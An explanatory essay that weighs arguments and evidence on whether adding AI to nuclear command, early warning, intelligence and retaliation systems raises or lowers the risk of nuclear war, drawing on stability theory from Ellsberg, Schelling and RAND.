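# Whether integrating AI into nuclear forces raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war

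## Nuclear forces, strategic stability and the kinds of AI in question

Nine states possess nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Some of them have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in and around their nuclear forces, so far mostly for supporting jobs such as maintenance, cybersecurity and sorting intelligence. Analysts disagree about how this affects the risk of nuclear war. Some expect fewer human errors and better information for leaders in a crisis. Others expect new kinds of error, less time to think, and rivals who fear that their own weapons are no longer safe. Some doubt that AI will change the risk much, and others say the effect depends on the task and the country.

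Nobody has published operational records that could settle whether integrating AI into nuclear forces raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, holds that the integration is at too early a stage to assess empirically. The debate therefore rests largely on theory, historical analogy and experiments outside real command posts. Strategists worked out a good part of the theory around 1960, with bombers and radar in mind.

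### What nuclear forces do

A nuclear force consists of warheads, the missiles and aircraft that carry them, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 comprises the people, sensors, computers, links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch, officers judge whether the signal is real, and a head of government or a small group decides how to respond. Any order must then reach the crews in silos, submarines and aircraft.

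According to Horowitz, a person has to activate the Emergency Action Message system in the United States, but automation already carries the launch order from there to commanders in the field. In China, nuclear authority rests with the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, according to research cited in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). The commission's orders in a nuclear campaign would most likely go straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands.

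Governments say the main purpose of nuclear forces is to deter an attack on their country. That requires a second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In a 1961 budget message quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964), President John F. Kennedy asked for retaliatory forces that would "survive a first strike" and "inflict unacceptable loss".

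If a state's nuclear forces could not survive a first strike, a rival could hope to destroy them and escape retaliation. Knowing this, the state has a reason to fire early in any confrontation, before it loses the chance, which gives the rival a reason to fear attack.

Owning nuclear weapons does not automatically give a state second-strike capability. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made this point at the end of the 1950s in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, now on Air & Space Forces Magazine's website. He thought the nuclear balance was precarious and that deterrence would take continuing effort and hard choices, while most of his contemporaries thought the balance was so stable that aggression would be insane.

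The technical history partly supports him. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) recounts how accurate warheads made missiles in fixed silos vulnerable. The study was written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with long ties to the US military. The United States, Russia and China responded to this vulnerability by putting weapons on submarines and mobile launchers, which survive because an enemy cannot find them. Counterforce, meaning attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and command system rather than its cities, therefore depends on finding targets. Many strategists consider AI relevant for this reason, since current systems are good at finding things in large volumes of sensor data.

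### Five routes to nuclear war

Claims that AI raises or lowers "the risk" often concern only one of several ways in which a nuclear war could start:

- Deliberate war: a government decides, without any immediate fear of attack, that using nuclear weapons serves it better than the alternatives.
- Preemptive war: a government that would rather have peace strikes because it believes that the other side is about to.
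- Inadvertent escalation: a government acts on purpose, but the act has an effect on the opponent that it did not intend or foresee. An air raid on a radar site that happens to serve the enemy's nuclear warning network is the usual sort of example.
- Accidental war: a technical fault, a false warning or a human mistake sets it off.
- Unauthorized use: somebody with access to the weapons fires them without a valid order.

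Preemptive and accidental war can overlap. A leader who launches because a computer has wrongly reported incoming missiles makes a preemptive decision, perhaps a logical one given the information available, but the cause is an accident. Writers normally classify such a case as accidental war. The economist Thomas Schelling also mentions a variant that strategists call catalytic war, in which a mischievous third party provokes two others into war by an act that neither can trace.

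AI could affect the likelihood of war by every one of these routes, raising it for some and lowering it for others. A program that double-checks warning data might make accidental war less likely, while the same country's program for locating enemy submarines might make preemptive war more likely. Estimating the net effect would require knowing how likely war by each route was to begin with, and nobody knows that precisely.

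### Three kinds of stability

Strategists usually discuss the risk of nuclear war in terms of stability rather than probability. Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed rival has a strong incentive to strike first or escalate. It has three parts.

Deterrence stability exists when no state expects to gain from a surprise attack, because retaliation would be devastating. Crisis stability exists when neither side in a confrontation feels pressure to strike first for fear of being struck. Arms-race stability, which changes the most slowly of the three, exists when neither side feels it must build more or different weapons to keep its deterrent credible.

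Authors use these terms differently, which explains some apparent disagreements about AI. Geist and Lohn call the first kind "first-strike stability", and they define arms-race stability as the absence of inequalities in military capability that one side could exploit. An older RAND study defined first-strike stability as the likelihood that no one carries out a nuclear first strike over some period, such as the next hundred years. On that definition, an attack caused by confusion would count against stability as much as a planned one. Horowitz uses "strategic stability" more broadly, to mean that two or more countries perceive a stable balance of power and see no need to start or escalate a war unless they do so deliberately. On his usage, a war that both governments chose deliberately would not show that the situation had been unstable. So two authors who agree on every fact about a new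 surveillance system can still disagree about its effect on stability. One may write that it leaves stability intact because it gives no one a reason to attack, and the other that it undermines stability because the rival will respond by building more missiles.

The three kinds can also conflict, and automated retaliation is the clearest case. A computer that fired the surviving missiles as soon as its sensors registered a nuclear attack would be an excellent deterrent to a surprise attack, because an attacker could no longer hope to kill the leaders before they gave an order, or hope that they would lose their nerve. Geist and Lohn write that the threat of overwhelming, automatic retaliation deters surprise attack best.

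Geist and Lohn conclude that using the same machine in a confrontation like those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s would be "a recipe for disaster". In such a crisis, both governments move forces around to show resolve, crews are nervous, and sensors pick up unusual activity everywhere. The machine could mistake a signal or a fault for an attack, and no leader could call it back. The opponent would know this, and would have one more reason to think that missiles might soon be on their way.

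The Soviet Union built a partial version of this idea, the Perimeter system, and some Americans have proposed AI-based equivalents. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. How attractive such a proposal seems depends heavily on the kind of attack one has in mind.

### When striking first looks better

A short calculation shows how crisis stability can fail even when both sides want peace. A leader suspects that a rival is about to attack and can either strike now or wait. Let L1 be the loss the leader expects after striking first, L2 the loss if the rival strikes first, and p the leader's estimate of the probability that the rival is about to strike. Continued peace counts as no loss.

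Striking costs L1 for certain. Waiting costs L2 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss from waiting is p × L2. Striking first looks better when p × L2 is greater than L1, which is to say when

p > L1/L2.

If L1 is 60 and L2 is 100, in any unit of damage, the threshold is 0.6, so striking first makes sense only if the leader puts the chance of an attack above 60 percent. Suppose the leader's country then acquires an AI system that tracks more of the rival's hidden missiles, so that fewer of them would survive to hit back. (Whether AI can do this is contested.) If L1 falls to 20, the threshold falls to 0.2. A leader who puts the chance of an attack at 30 percent would have waited before but would now strike, even though the rival's intentions have not changed.

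The rival's threshold also falls, because being struck first is now worse for it. It would lose most of its weapons, and with them its means of limiting the damage or retaliating. If its L2 rises from 100 to 150 and its L1 stays at 60, its threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.4. The tracking system has made both governments more willing to strike first, and the rival may do so even though it didn't buy the system.

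A country may also suffer a loss without a nuclear war, for example if it is losing a conventional war or about to be humiliated. If that loss is C, the threshold becomes (L1 − C)/(L2 − C). The figures below are all invented to show the pattern.

| Situation | Cost of no nuclear war (C) | L1 | L2 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tracking | 0 | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| After AI tracking | 0 | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
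| The rival, once its forces are exposed | 0 | 60 | 150 | 0.40 |
| Before AI tracking, losing a crisis | 15 | 60 | 100 | 0.53 |
| After AI tracking, losing a crisis | 15 | 20 | 100 | 0.06 |

A severe crisis brings the threshold for launching a first strike close to zero if the consequences of striking have come to seem tolerable, but barely lowers it if a first strike would be ruinous anyway.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, set out this reasoning in a talk in December 1960. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) compares three outcomes for each side: no all-out war, striking first, and being struck first. It defines "critical risk" as the probability of an enemy attack at which a government would be indifferent between striking and waiting. This equals L1/L2, where L1 is the loss from striking first and L2 is the loss from being struck first, both measured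 relative to no war.

Ellsberg cared mostly about the Soviet Union's critical risk, which he thought American policy ought to keep high. If it were low, a Soviet strike could look like a rational response even to the ambiguous signs of an American attack that any warning system occasionally produces. He proposed protecting America's retaliatory forces without making them much better at striking first, by relying on missile submarines, bombers on airborne alert, and hardened or mobile missiles. If this went far enough that striking first was no better for Moscow than being struck, the critical risk would reach 1, and the Soviets would wait even if they were sure that an attack was coming.

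Ellsberg also worked through an example that resembles the tracking case. He argued that putting American medium-range missiles on fixed, unprotected sites in Europe would add almost nothing to deterrence, because a well-planned Soviet strike would easily destroy them. The idea had seemed natural in the late 1950s, since more American missiles were thought to mean a worse outcome for a Soviet attacker. In Ellsberg's analysis, the missiles would mainly make an American first strike much more damaging to the Soviets and more attractive to the Americans. Both critical risks would fall, and the Soviets, seeing this, would have grounds to raise their estimate of p.

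The same paper contains a second measure, the margin by which waiting beats striking, which deserves more use than it gets. With p at 0.1, the leader waits in both of the table's first two rows, but waiting wins by 50 units in the first and only 10 in the second. Ellsberg supposed that the worse a strike looks compared with waiting, the more care a government will take to guard against accidents, false alarms, hasty decisions and unauthorized acts. He offered this as a plausible assumption and had no data for it. If he was right, a thin margin raises the risk of accidental and unauthorized war as well as preemptive war.

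### Where p comes from

Ellsberg took the fear of attack as given. Two years earlier, in the RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) had asked whether such fear could reinforce itself. The paper later became a chapter of his best-known book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other might, out of the same fear.

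Schelling found that suspicion does not multiply, at least between two players who calculate coolly and know the basic odds, though he had expected the mathematics to show that it would. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking through madness, misjudgment or a mistake. When that chance is 0.2 on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back, and further rounds of "he thinks that I think" don't change the decision. When it is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Fear of attack changes the decision only when the chance passes 0.5.

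An imperfect warning system restores the spiral. It can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given amount of money and ingenuity, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid will therefore tell its officers to react to weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it attacks by mistake. Its rival notices and does the same. Each side's probability of attacking then rises gradually with the other's, without anyone being irrational. Both would be better off if both relaxed, but neither can verify how much evidence the other requires before reacting.

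Schelling makes two points in passing that matter for AI. The first is that a side may gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, since an enemy confident in its warning has less reason to be jumpy. The second is that better warning technology does not always help, because some improvements may lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms than before. The effect of a better sensor therefore depends on how its users respond to it as well as on its error rate in testing.

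### What the calculation leaves out

The threshold depends on what a leader believes, because the leader knows L1 only from briefings, which may be wrong. Geist and Lohn emphasize that a tracking system can be destabilizing merely because it is perceived as capable, and that one that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that works. An overconfident general can therefore lower the threshold even if the hardware stays the same.

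Governments also have more options than the two in the formula. They can disperse their forces, raise the alert level, call the rival government, or use one weapon as a warning. The formula also assigns a single payoff to striking first, although the result depends a good deal on whether the rival's missiles are still in their silos or about to launch. Schelling's version does allow for a simultaneous attack. The formula includes only two players, while today's nuclear rivalries overlap. Geist and Lohn note that China must consider the United States, Russia and India at once, and India must consider China and Pakistan. A missile force that China builds with the United States in mind looks to India much like one built against India.

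The calculation's most important limit for the debate on AI is that it covers only one of the five routes. It applies to a leader who calculates, not to a technician who loads the wrong tape or a colonel who acts on his own. A threshold of 0.2 is also still far above the probability that any sane government assigns to an attack within the hour on an ordinary day, so a lower threshold does not start a war by itself. It becomes dangerous when a crisis or a false alarm raises p to that level. Ellsberg described his framework as "in no sense a machine for providing answers" and hoped only that it would prompt better questions. It is still useful for sorting claims about AI into those about L1 and L2, those about p, and the many about accidents, which the formula does not cover.

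### What counts as AI

In this literature, "AI" covers at least four things. One is rule-based automation, which follows "if-then" instructions that programmers wrote in advance. Horowitz notes that many parts of the nuclear infrastructure have had some automation since the 1960s. In the late 1980s, an ambitious American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use rule-based "expert systems" to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles.

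Machine learning is software that derives its behaviour from patterns in data. A narrow machine-learning system does one job, such as picking out missile launchers in satellite images, and often gives a confidence score with its results. Such systems are typically brittle, meaning that they tend to do well on familiar inputs and fail abruptly on unfamiliar ones. A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning system trained on very large amounts of text. It can write, summarise, plan and advise, so it can help people interpret a crisis as well as help process sensor data. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Horowitz describes it as able to follow broad instructions and design its own subsidiary programs, but he leaves it out of his analysis.

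He also warns that "AI" tends to mean whatever computers cannot yet do. People called chess programs AI until the programs won, then called them ordinary programming. Readers may therefore apply evidence about one kind of AI to another. An experiment in which a chatbot plays a president provides little evidence about a classifier that looks for missile plumes. A false alarm from a Soviet computer in 1983 involved no machine learning, so it is at best an analogy for either.

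### Where integration stood in late 2026

American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). The United States is also modernising its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but AI has not so far been central to that effort. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued in some areas, such as NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Scharre and Depp are well-informed outsiders, and no official figures exist to check their judgment against.

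Most other evidence comes from scattered technical, media and industry reports, which Saalman collected for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in February 2026. For the United States, they point to AI in diagnostics, aircraft maintenance and warhead stockpile management, and to the use of OpenAI's models at the national laboratories. For China, they mention AI in missile guidance, radars, early-warning platforms and bombers. For India, the clearest signs concern the manufacture of nuclear-capable missiles. Many of these systems are only "nuclear-related", and a report that a radar incorporates AI does not show how much an officer relies on its output. Saalman's survey does not cover Russia. Geist and Lohn described one Russian project, the Status-6 nuclear torpedo, which has to steer itself across an ocean because underwater communication is so difficult.

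Pressure to adopt AI across the American armed forces has grown sharply. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The memorandum directs the department to become an "AI-first warfighting force" and sets up seven fast-track projects, according to Courtney in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. A report by Air University quotes Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, summing up the approach as "Speed wins; speed dominates". Foreign Policy's April article, *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), reports that the military used AI in the war on Iran to synthesise intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike plans. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report plans to put commercial LLMs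 on both classified and unclassified networks.

None of this contradicts the verdict Scharre and Depp gave five months after the strategy appeared, but it does mean that "AI in nuclear forces" describes the exposure too narrowly. An intelligence summary drafted by an LLM on an ordinary military network could shape what a president believes about an enemy's intentions (p in the formula) without any change to the nuclear command system.

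The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. Britain and France have made similar statements, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under these commitments, a person could still base the final decision on a warning, an assessment and a list of options that all came from machines. The commitments may also be shifting. Saalman observes that a Chinese white paper of November 2025 went back to the vaguer phrase "relevant weapon systems", that India has avoided nuclear commitments of this kind, and that the Trump administration issued no posture review in 2025.

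There is little later news. The Russian outlet Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the United States, Russia and China were seeking an agreement on human control around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18–19 November 2026. According to the same report, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems, and no nuclear-armed state supported it.

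## The case that AI lowers the risk

People who expect AI to make nuclear war less likely mostly want it to help those who already run nuclear forces: officers watching for an attack, analysts reading intelligence, technicians maintaining the weapons, and leaders who may have only minutes to understand what is happening. Hardly any of them want a computer to decide on a launch. They compare AI with how people actually perform in these jobs, including their mistakes. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, the deterrence specialist Adam Lowther (2019) complained that sceptics expect AI to be right every time, a standard nobody applies to people.

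Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who used to work on strategic stability for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, makes the case most systematically. In a short paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he judges how much risk AI would add to each of the five standard functions of nuclear command.

| Function | What AI might do | Added risk, according to Long |
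|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data | Probably modest |
| Decision-making | Retrieve information, then recommend options | Grows with each step; extreme if AI decides alone |
| Planning | Sort satellite images, plan bomber routes, draft new strike options | On the lower side |
| Force management | Predict breakdowns, run logistics, update codes and software | Modest or negligible |
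| Force direction | Reroute orders when links fail; reassign missiles during an attack | Low for rerouting, high for reassigning |

These are one expert's judgments, and he offers no measurements to support them.

### Warning of an attack

American early warning uses satellites to detect the heat of a missile launch and long-range radars to confirm that there is a missile. Long suggests that AI could compare new signals with records of past launches and add intelligence about a rival's readiness and the movements of its patrols. An officer would then learn sooner whether an odd signal fitted anything else the rival was doing.

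Fewer false alarms would make accidental war less likely, and fewer missed attacks would make a surprise attack less tempting. Governments that fear losing their missiles in a first strike plan to launch while the enemy's warheads are still in the air, which makes any false alarm far more dangerous. Geist and Lohn say more reliable warning would also ease this conflict between deterring an attack and avoiding an accident, though they add that it could embolden an aggressor who believed he could now predict escalation.

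This claim holds only if the software outperforms the existing equipment during an attack, and no one has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. Long thinks AI excels at tasks with extensive historical data, such as records of past launches. Horowitz objects that developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks. Both are right, because decades of test launches have produced plenty of data on what a missile looks like but none on a large attack by a determined enemy.

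### Mistakes in routine work

Long expects the clearest gains in logistics and maintenance, where nuclear forces most resemble a large civilian business. Software that tracks parts, weapons and codes could catch mistakes before they cause accidents. He suggests it might help prevent errors like those the US Air Force made in handling nuclear weapons and components in 2007. He also thinks machine sorting of satellite images may reduce the risk of another mistake like the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In a war between nuclear powers, hitting the wrong building could cause inadvertent escalation.

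The benefit depends on people trusting the software about as much as its reliability warrants. Horowitz describes an early "hype" period in which users think a new system is better than it is and stop looking for its errors. Later, users can trust it too little and ignore it even though it has become reliable. Participants in RAND's workshops similarly thought that the riskiest time would come just after a new capability appeared. They expected AI to eventually make fewer errors than people, particularly if it had years of peace in which to mature, but a crisis could come before then.

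### Reading a rival's intentions

O'Brien (2019), who opposes automated launch, gives a good historical example in *Whither Skynet?*. American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads. Later photographs showed the same ship unloading in Cuba, shortly before the missile crisis of October 1962. Analysts did not connect the two sets of photographs until January 1963. In the meantime, American commanders planned to bomb and invade the island without knowing that the CIA already held strong evidence of nuclear warheads there.

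Software that linked the photographs soon enough could have shown President Kennedy what an invasion of Cuba might face. O'Brien thinks such tools would be invaluable in a crisis, partly because intelligence agencies not only warn leaders of an attack but also reassure them when none is coming. He also points to a backlog of unused data, citing a finding that in 2014 the US Navy was using as little as 5 percent of what its sensors collected.

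Geist and Lohn extend the idea to peacetime. If no state could prepare an attack in secret, allies would need less reassurance, the United States could keep a smaller arsenal, and its rivals would have less to fear. They attach three conditions to this virtuous cycle. All sides need equally good intelligence, since the side with worse intelligence would otherwise feel exposed. The rivals' intentions must be benign. And officials' confidence in the system must be justified.

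The first condition looks the least likely to hold, because states seek better intelligence largely to know more than their rivals. The third failed in the Soviet Union, where a computer program called VRYAN assessed the risk of an American first strike, an early attempt to calculate p in Ellsberg's formula. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that officials supplied the program with selected data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggressiveness. The resulting bias contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983, when the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise.

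### Advice on escalation

American presidents already have a decision aid, a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. Long imagines it changing in small steps. Someone puts the binder on a tablet, links it to databases, adds software that predicts what the president is trying to find out, and finally lets the software recommend courses of action with their pros and cons. He thinks each step could be reasonable but is probably riskier than the one before.

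Geist and Lohn describe an AI adviser with no connection to the launchers. It would advise leaders on how a rival might interpret a move and whether a response was likely to widen the war. In 2018, they thought an AI could plausibly do at least part of this job by 2040. If effective, it could reduce the risk of war by helping leaders avoid some of the errors people make under pressure.

An AI adviser could also lower the risk if the adversary were given a copy of its algorithm, which Geist and Lohn call radical transparency. The adversary could then enter a move it was considering, such as an air raid on a radar site, and see whether the program treated that move as a step towards nuclear war. Much inadvertent escalation happens because one side does not know the other's limits, and Geist and Lohn write that sharing a sufficiently robust program might make miscalculation "nearly impossible".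 They borrow a principle from cryptography, that a well-designed system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A country could make an adviser that met this standard public with little loss of security.

They acknowledge that a rival could use its copy to go right up to the limit. It might also search for inputs that fool the program, perhaps a pattern of launches that the program would classify as harmless during a real attack. The copy also predicts only the advice. If the president is free to ignore that advice, the rival still doesn't know what the president will do, and if not, the machine is making the decision. The scheme therefore works only if leaders follow the advice fairly reliably, the rival can confirm that its copy matches the program in use, and the program withstands years of hostile testing.

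Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes a more modest proposal in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. He wants the Department of War to use AI, including LLMs, to estimate how an adversary would react to American moves. Planners would supply profiles of Chinese leaders, China's assumed objectives, the forces on both sides and each side's stakes. They could then ask the AI what would happen if American conventional weapons destroyed a naval base on Hainan island. Peters illustrates the output with invented figures: a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, 20 percent of no response, 10 percent of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and 2 percent of one on Hawaii.

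Planners who saw that a plan carried a 12 percent chance of nuclear retaliation might drop it, which would lower the risk of war. Peters insists that the model should be one input among several and should have no authority over targets or launches. But if the president ordered a nuclear strike, Peters would also use the model to look for the option most likely to end the war.

He says it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict an adversary's reaction better than people can, but nobody knows how to check whether it can. The United States has never attacked Hainan, so no one can say whether an AI's estimate of 12 percent is better than a general's guess of 30. An estimate that is too low would matter more than one that is too high, because it could persuade planners to order a strike they would otherwise have thought too dangerous.

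### Checking treaties

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose replacing its inspections with "cooperative technical means". They expected that losing the treaty's limits and information exchanges would increase mistrust and lead both militaries to plan for the worst case.

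AI could help governments verify each other's forces by remote sensing. Satellites and other sensors produce far more images than people can examine, and AI could pick out the few that show new silos or unexplained construction. A government that can check its rival's forces has less reason to assume the worst, and so less reason to build more missiles or fear a sudden attack. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) list undeclared uranium mines, production plants and weapons stores among the things monitors would have to find. They think remote monitoring could make verification more robust and less intrusive, though they expect it to complement inspections on the ground.

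Monitoring can also help an attacker. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) observes that most research on new verification technology considers only the gain in transparency. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work War on the Rocks summarises, argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses. This matters little for missiles in fixed silos, whose locations are already known, but a system good enough to count mobile launchers might also be good enough to target them, which would lower the threshold for a first strike. AI verification will reduce the risk only if it can confirm numbers without revealing locations.

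One group at RAND's 2017 workshops suggested, as a provocation, that a future AI could itself be the arms-control regime, monitoring compliance and ruling on violations without human input. This might remove the suspicion that accusations of cheating are politically motivated. But both governments would have to trust the same software and sensors, and accept rulings against themselves.

### Crisis messages and software flaws

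Fighting could cut the links between leaders and their forces, or between governments. Long notes that American launch orders can travel by landline or radio on several frequencies, and that AI could find a working path when others fail. Engineers developed early packet switching, the technique behind the internet, for similar conditions. Participants at the roundtable where Long presented his ideas also discussed building on CATALINK, a concept for resilient communication in crises.

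A leader who expects to stay in contact has less reason to fire early or to hand launch authority to subordinates, and can still call off an attack or explain an accident to the other side. But even with working links, the rival government must believe that a message is genuine and want to answer it. One panelist at the roundtable argued that the slowness of human diplomacy can calm a crisis, in which case a faster channel would not always help.

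AI tools could search a country's own nuclear command system for software flaws. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which many players who could exploit a flaw in the enemy's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Repairing flaws would remove that temptation and give leaders more reason to trust their warning screens. This approach works if defenders find and repair flaws faster than attackers with similar tools can exploit them.

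### Automated retaliation

A few writers argue that AI should do more than assist. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argues that new weapons may soon leave the president too little time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, land-based missiles take about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles take about 15. The article quotes a RAND engineer who put the flight time of a hypersonic cruise missile at perhaps six minutes. Deterrence weakens if an enemy thinks it can destroy the American leadership before any order goes out.

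Lowther and McGiffin consider three other remedies: forces that can survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on strong intelligence, and American missiles placed close enough to put rivals under the same time pressure. They find drawbacks in all three and offer AI as a fourth, but say that choosing among them is not their main concern.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* explained the mechanism more fully five years later. In peacetime, a new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. If the system detected an attack, it would select the response that fitted best. In manual mode it would show the president that response, while in automatic mode it would authorise the response without the president. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy. Several algorithms of different design would have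 to agree at each stage, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

O'Brien rejects the premise that new weapons leave leaders less time to respond. He points out that hypersonic glide vehicles are slower over long distances than ordinary ballistic missiles, so they give leaders more warning. Cruise missiles off the American coast have threatened Washington for decades. Even a successful strike on the capital would leave missile submarines at sea. O'Brien suggests giving their crews sealed instructions and restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft.

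His other objection concerns false triggers. Before a war, an enemy has good reason to flood American sensors with misleading data, and once fighting starts it may destroy the sensors and communication links. The system may then fire by mistake if it treats lost data as a sign of attack, or fail to fire when it should if it ignores the loss. The requirement that several algorithms agree helps only if they don't share blind spots, which is hard to ensure when they rely on the same sensors. When they disagree, the decision goes back to people, who then have even less time. The president would also be switching the system to automatic in a crisis, when ambiguous signals are most common.

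Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more credible by asking British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear use if NATO intervened with missiles or strike aircraft. In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, respondents put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would carry out the threat than when Putin would decide. The share strongly opposed to defying the threat was also higher, at 20 percent compared with 10.9 percent. The automated version stated outright that a computer would make the final decision, a sentence the researchers removed for a second public experiment and a third with 117 members of Parliament. They report that all three experiments gave at least some evidence that automation makes a threat more credible or more effective, but they call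 that evidence somewhat inconsistent.

These experiments concern a threat made to protect a conquest. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is easier to believe, so automating it adds less credibility. The respondents also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. A real enemy might not have that confirmation, and specialists still disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter.

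Automated retaliation could therefore lower the risk only for a state that cannot otherwise guarantee a response, whose rivals believe the system is active, and whose sensors almost never mistake a crisis for an attack. Long argues that the Soviet Union built Perimeter because it had no clear line of succession and its political leaders and military did not trust each other. The United States has dealt with the same problem by delegating authority and planning for succession.

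## The case that AI raises the risk

Most writers who think AI makes nuclear war more likely worry about governments adopting software before understanding it, and about ordinary military AI changing what leaders believe in a crisis. They do not expect a computer to start a nuclear war by itself.

### Adopting AI too early

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), written after a two-year project at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that a government that fears falling behind a rival has a reason to field AI before it has finished testing it. The temptation is greatest for the state with the weaker technology. Testing was also unusually hard at the time because engineers had no reliable way to verify that a machine-learning system was safe, so a state in a hurry would have to lower its standards.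 In a nuclear force, even a simple malfunction in a peripheral system could have dramatic consequences.

People can also misuse a system that works. Boulanin and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*' shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as a case of operators trusting automation too little. They blame two incidents in Iraq in 2003, in which Patriot missile batteries hit friendly forces, on operators who lost track of events and could not catch up in time.

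### Harm before anything is fielded

The same study argues that AI can damage relations between nuclear-armed states before anyone has a working nuclear application. Satellites can't count software the way they count missile silos, and an autonomous drone looks much like a remotely piloted one. A government must therefore guess what its rival's AI can do, or will be able to do in ten years, and it may overestimate.

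Boulanin and colleagues list five ways a government frightened by a rival's AI might respond. It could join the competition in AI, build more or newer nuclear weapons, abandon a restraint such as a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, put its forces on higher alert, or automate retaliation. Any of these could make war more likely, even if the rival's AI never worked. After the United States announced its Third Offset Strategy in 2014, a plan to keep its lead in conventional forces through new technology, Russians openly discussed building more or newer nuclear weapons.

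AI could also give one side such an advantage in conventional war that the other turns to nuclear weapons. In the extended version of Ellsberg's formula, this advantage raises C, the loss the weaker side expects without a nuclear war, and so lowers its threshold for striking first. If C rises above L1, the weaker side prefers to strike even when it is sure that no nuclear attack is coming. Several participants in SIPRI's workshops found this path more credible than a preventive strike based on an AI prediction. They doubted that any government would trust such a prediction, because the AI would lack real attacks to learn from.

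Boulanin and colleagues wrote that it was too early to determine AI's net effect, and found it hard to imagine AI alone triggering the use of nuclear weapons. Some workshop participants thought that fear of AI would lead a state to raise its alert level only if relations were already deteriorating badly. On this view, AI aggravates dangers that have other causes, so its contribution is difficult to measure.

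### Escalation from outside the nuclear forces

SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, June 2025) concentrates on AI systems in conventional forces. Promises to keep a human in charge of nuclear launches do not cover these systems.

AI used in conventional warfare could raise the risk of nuclear war because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment, a problem strategists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers fire missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. If a state used AI to mount a cyberattack on such a satellite for conventional reasons, the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

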